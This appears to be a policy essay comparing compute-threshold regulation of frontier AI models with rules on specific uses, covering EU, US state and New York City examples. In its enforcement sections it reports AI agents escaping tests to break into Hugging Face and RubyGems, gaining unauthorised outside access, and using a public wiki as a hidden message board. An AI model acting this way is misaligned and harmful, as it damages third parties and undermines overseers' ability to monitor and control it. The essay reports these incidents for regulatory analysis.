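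A test of reach would hardly help identify ESM3, since few businesses need to design proteins. A capability test could help if it covered biology specifically, but the tests developers use for chatbots are mostly questions in human language, which ESM3 can't answer.

### How to revise the thresholds

The simplest change would be to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ operations, the level used in the American state laws. This would partly address the concern of David Sacks, who warned that a threshold of 10²⁵ in Anthropic's draft bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St. On Epoch's 2025 list, only Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10²⁶, although several models had no estimate.

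Raising the compute threshold would only temporarily reduce the number of models it covers. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its slower and faster scenarios ranged from 10 to 80 models by 2027. A higher threshold would also still miss R1 and ESM3, which are already below the current one.

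Lawmakers could instead tie the threshold to the largest known training run. A threshold set at a tenth of GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute would now be about 9.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the largest run grew by a factor of 4.3 over the next year, the recent average for notable models, the threshold would rise to about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch found that typically about three notable models have been within a factor of ten of the year's largest, and its middle projection for 2030 is eleven. A relative threshold would keep the number of covered models small without a new political fight every two years.

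A moving threshold requires somebody to know the size of the largest training run, which companies may want to keep secret. It would also worsen the moving-target problem, since a developer could leave the tier because a rival had trained a bigger model. To prevent this, the law could move the threshold only for new models and release an older model from the tier only after a test showed that it no longer added serious risk.

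Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose another approach for companies that modify a general-purpose model. It combines a compute threshold with a structured review of whether the modification creates a new risk or makes an existing one worse. This might cover a modification that removes a model's refusals, even though removing them takes far less compute than the Commission's one-third threshold. The disadvantage is that the company can no longer determine its legal position by calculation alone, and the reviewer needs to know what to look for.

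For biology, *The Case for ESM3* suggests four remedies that the EU could combine:

- The Commission could read "general-purpose" broadly enough to include ESM3 and then designate it as a systemic-risk model.
- It could rewrite its guidelines to drop the language requirement, or to recognise models that do many different tasks within one field.
- The Parliament and Council could amend the Act so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it was general-purpose.
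- The EU could use other laws, such as export controls on technology with military uses or the proposed Biotech Act.

The paper's preferred option is designation, together with new guidelines. The Commission could do both itself, so this would be quick, but a developer could argue in court that a protein model isn't general-purpose in any ordinary sense. Amending the Act would be slower but much clearer. Export controls wouldn't stop someone inside the EU from misusing a model.

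The United States tried a separate threshold for biology. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on models trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10²³ operations, and set the general threshold at 10²⁶. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Training the large version of ESM3 used about ten times as many operations as the biological threshold, while the open version was far below it. Lowering the threshold to cover the open version would also bring in many harmless research models. The EU would do better to first ask developers of biological models a few simple questions, such as whether the training data includes human viruses and whether they plan to publish the weights. Only models whose developers gave worrying answers would then need expensive tests.

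Reach fits poorly into any of these revisions because it concerns a different danger, dependence on a single model. If half of Europe's hospitals rely on a mediocre model, its developer should have to keep the service running, warn the hospitals before changing it and help them arrange a backup.

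## What each approach has cost and whether it can be enforced

Even a well-chosen threshold achieves little if regulators can't enforce the duties attached to it, or if complying costs more than the harm it prevents. Critics of model rules say they burden innovators and require expertise that governments lack. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that rules on use can be even more burdensome. Businesses that use AI bear the costs of those rules first, but developers suffer too if those businesses use less AI in response.

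Neither approach has a long record. Texas and Colorado both retreated from broad rules on use before enforcing them, and the EU has postponed most of its own. The European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU's rules on models for only four months.

### A job advert in Texas

HB 1709, a bill in the Texas legislature in early 2025, would have regulated AI that was a substantial factor in a "consequential decision", meaning one that significantly affects a person's access to things such as credit, housing or employment opportunities. A business using such a system would have had to write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, its data and the risk of discrimination.

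Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that this could have covered an employer that only advertised a job on social media. The platform's software chooses which users see the advert, and people who never see it are less likely to apply. The software could therefore have counted as a substantial factor in their access to the job, and the employer as the business using it. The employer, like thousands of others advertising on the same platform, would then have had to assess software it had never seen.

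An employer could have replied that showing someone an advert isn't a decision about their employment. That argument might well have succeeded, but a cautious company would probably have paid a lawyer to check or written the assessment anyway. The bill exempted small businesses, which limited the total cost.

The concern behind the bill was real. In 2019 Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues bought job adverts on Facebook without asking it to favour either sex. The audience for lumber job adverts was about 90 percent male, and the audience for supermarket cashier adverts was about 85 percent female. The bill mistakenly put the duty on advertisers, who could do little about this skew, when the platform could have tested its software once for all of them.

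Texas dropped the bill and passed a much lighter one, HB 149, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It has no high-risk category and requires no impact assessments from private businesses. It mainly bans developing or deploying AI with intent to cause certain harms, such as unlawful discrimination or encouraging suicide. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and a company gets 60 days to correct a violation before facing a fine.

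The new Texas law costs little to comply with because it requires little. It states that unequal results aren't enough to prove an intention to discriminate. If the hiring tool in the earlier example marked down foreign-sounding names by accident, neither the software firm nor its customers would break this law, though an employer could still be liable under federal employment law.

### Colorado's law, replaced before it began

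Colorado went further than Texas. Its AI Act, signed in May 2024, required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk-management programme, assess each system every year and let people appeal decisions, although those with fewer than 50 employees could be exempt from some of these duties. Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect.

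They struggled to agree on how to change the law. In August 2025 they delayed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026, and in May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and the impact assessments. Businesses will instead have to tell people when software plays a material part in an important decision, explain unfavourable results, and let them correct wrong data and ask for a human review.

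Colorado's original law therefore never produced a penalty or an impact assessment that anyone could examine. Its history supports Ball and Ramakrishnan in one respect, since a law that binds every large employer, bank and landlord gives many people a reason to oppose it. But California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have bound only a handful of developers, so rules on use aren't the only ones that meet political resistance.

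### What happened when New York City enforced a hiring rule

New York City has a longer record than either state. Since July 2023 it has enforced a law on automated hiring tools that requires employers to get an independent bias audit of the tool each year, publish a summary and notify applicants.

Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers in the city and found published audits from only 18. They couldn't tell how many of the other 373 were breaking the law, because it applies only to tools that largely replace or outweigh human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. Outsiders can't distinguish an employer that wrongly decides it is exempt from one that uses no AI.

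The city relied mainly on complaints. According to a December 2025 audit by the state comptroller, it received two in two years. Applicants seldom know that a tool rejected them, so they have little reason to complain. City officials reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible ones.

This is one poorly drafted law in one city, and a register of high-risk systems like the EU's should make at least the suppliers easier to find. Still, this case is some of the best evidence available on enforcing rules about use, and it suggests that the hardest part may be finding out who is using which systems.

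### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

The Digital Omnibus delayed the rules for listed sensitive uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It delayed the rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, by a year, to 2 August 2028.

In its November 2025 proposal, the Commission cited late technical standards, missing national authorities, and the higher costs companies would face if they had to comply without standards or guidance. The European standards bodies were originally due to finish the standards in April 2025. Without them, a firm selling a hiring tool knows that the tool must be suitably accurate but has no agreed way to show that it is.

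The complaint about national authorities is easy to verify. Gao reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact.

Politics also mattered. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mercedes-Benz, asked for a two-year pause on both the high-risk rules and the rules for general-purpose models. The EU delayed only the high-risk rules. One likely reason is that the model rules were easier to get ready. Neither set of rules had a harmonised standard, but for the model rules the Commission could fill the gap with a code of practice for a few dozen companies, and it has a single office to enforce them.

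Some of the EU's rules on use already apply. The first bans took effect in February 2025. New transparency duties, such as telling people when they are talking to a chatbot, began on 2 August 2026 (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Most of the rules on use, including all those specific to hiring tools, remain untested. The Commission is still preparing the form that public bodies will use to assess effects on fundamental rights. It will take comments until 15 January 2027 (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

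### The AI Office's first requests

The Commission's powers over model developers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission can act through the AI Office to demand information, test a model or have others test it, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Before issuing an order, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue with the company, which can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

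The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with annual revenue of €20 million could therefore be fined up to 75 percent of it. A company can also be fined for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

The office has few people to do this. According to Stan, its evaluation unit had 36 staff a few days before the powers began. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified twelve companies with models above the EU's compute threshold. That works out to about three staff per company, and some of these companies release several models a year.

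On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers in the systemic-risk tier received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

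The office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. It chose those that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. The copyright and summary duties apply to every provider of a general-purpose model, so these requests don't depend on the systemic-risk tier.

### From questions to a possible investigation

Virkkunen didn't name the companies that received the August requests, and said the Commission had skipped some because it was already in close contact with them. OpenAI and Anthropic soon got closer attention, mainly because, during tests, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July and one of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

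More incidents came to light in September. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission said OpenAI had filed an incident report about it, but refused to say when the report arrived. The date matters because Article 55 requires reporting without undue delay, and Cornelißen cites a report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. On 11 September outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had also attacked RubyGems, a software distribution service, in May. A Commission spokesman said the same day that the developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

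OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over some documents voluntarily. The AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Act's scientific panel later contributed questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* states that the companies had to account for every case of a model breaching containment, including whether it affected the EU and what they had changed as a result. Uuk says the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

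Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. As of 6 December, the Commission said only that it was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. It has announced no fine and no finding that either company broke the Act.

### Does the law cover a failed test?

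The Act's exemption for research and testing before release would be an immediate obstacle to an investigation. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, who told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work. Scannell thinks it is a stretch to say that an agent has entered service because it escaped from a test.

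A Commission official described a narrower theory to Euronews, under which the Commission won't police the testing itself but can enforce the Act once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, so the July intrusion would qualify under this theory.

Scannell's reading fits the exemption better, at least for models that OpenAI had never released. The Commission's best argument is probably that Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use, which would make little sense if the Act covered nothing before release. The Commission also has a stronger case for GPT-5.6 Sol if that model was already on the EU market at the time. A company might add that the July intrusion happened before the Commission could impose fines, although the duties had applied for nearly a year.

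If the Commission loses this argument, the tier will not cover one of the dangers its supporters cite most often. Legislators could fix that by extending the duties to models a company tests or uses internally, as the American state laws partly do.

### Whether the tier tells regulators anything new

The first four months offer some evidence that regulating models directly produces information that regulating applications would not. The AI Office judged the voluntary documents too thin, so it probably needed its legal powers to get more. A regulator with power only over applications could not have obtained a complete list of containment failures, because no hospital or employer using the models could supply one.

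However, the public learned of the worst incidents from Hugging Face, the developers and independent researchers. The researchers' report on RubyGems appeared about four months after the attack. According to Bot Mutiny, the scientific panel itself worries that many incidents go unreported. The companies' answers to the AI Office's formal requests are confidential, so outsiders can't judge whether they revealed anything serious that the office didn't already know.

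The United States has no systemic-risk tier, but in October its Federal Trade Commission demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites. A regulator can apparently get some of the same information under general consumer-protection law. But the agency acted after the incidents were public, while the EU's tier requires developers to report their models and incidents without being asked.

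Most of the AI Office's questions concern the company more than any one model, and they would be just as relevant under a law that applied to companies based on their revenue or research spending.

It is also easier to get answers from developers than to check them. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups object that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. Some of this work has begun. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. The AI Office has also been asking experts how to run evaluations from inside a developer, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

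### What compliance might cost

All the available cost figures are forecasts, and they differ widely. In 2021 the Commission estimated that meeting the high-risk requirements would cost a supplier €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. It expected a business using such a system to spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes strict technology rules, estimated a much higher cost in the same year. It warned that a firm with €10 million in turnover could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system, or 4 percent of its turnover. The Commission's figures for a supplier come to less than 0.15 percent of that turnover.

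Most of the gap comes from the quality-management system, a firm's internal procedures for controlling how it designs and tests its products. A study for the Commission had estimated that creating one from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and the think tank counted this cost in full. Researchers behind the study objected that many firms already have such a system and would only need to adapt it. That is probably true of a medical-device maker but not of a recruitment start-up, so each estimate could be about right for a different firm.

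The Commission's figures imply that users would bear most of the cost. If the software firm in the hiring example sold its tool to 300 employers, the firm would pay up to €14,500 for the system, while the employers together would spend about €2 million a year on oversight. Much of that spending would be useful, because people checking the output often prevent the harm.

Deciding whether the rules apply also costs money. The appliedAI Institute, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, examined 106 business uses of AI in 2023. It classed 18 percent as high-risk and could not clearly classify another 40 percent.

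The systemic-risk tier has no comparable official estimate, because negotiators added it after the Commission had published its figures. If twelve developers each employed 100 people on the tier's duties at €300,000 a year per person, they would spend a total of €360 million a year. About 300,000 EU businesses with at least ten employees use AI. If 5 to 15 percent of them each had one high-risk use, they would together spend roughly €100 million to €290 million a year on oversight, based on the Commission's figures.

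These sums are too rough to show which regime costs more in total, but they suggest that the regimes spread the burden very differently. A developer with €10 billion in revenue would hardly notice €30 million, whereas €6,500 and a week of a manager's time could put a small employer off using AI at all. The comparison changes if a fixed compute threshold starts to cover small developers.

### Different gaps and different expertise

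| | Application rules | The EU's systemic-risk tier |
|---|---|---|
| Firms bound | Perhaps 15,000 to 45,000 businesses in the EU, plus public bodies and suppliers | About a dozen developers in mid-2025, and probably more now |
| How the regulator finds them | Registers, inspections and complaints | Notifications from developers, and estimates of compute |
| Expertise needed | Knowledge of hiring, medicine, lending and other fields, in every member state | A few specialists in AI testing, computer security and biology |
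| Record so far | Weak compliance in New York City; most EU duties not yet in force | Formal requests since August 2026; no findings or fines |
| Main gaps | Misuse by private individuals, and harm before release | Everyday harm, small but dangerous models, and possibly failed tests |

The numbers in the first column come from the rough calculation above, so they could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

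Existing officials can enforce application rules. A labour inspector knows what unfair hiring looks like and can compare the scores of similar applicants without understanding how the model works. But this approach needs many inspectors, and New York City found it hard to know where to send them. Model rules need far fewer officials, but each must understand systems that change every few months, and the companies they supervise can usually offer them much higher salaries.

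Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if companies try to stay just below a compute threshold, regulators may have to audit how those companies count operations. The audits would take up more of the specialists' scarce time without making any model safer. The AI Office hasn't reported a dispute over how a company counted operations.
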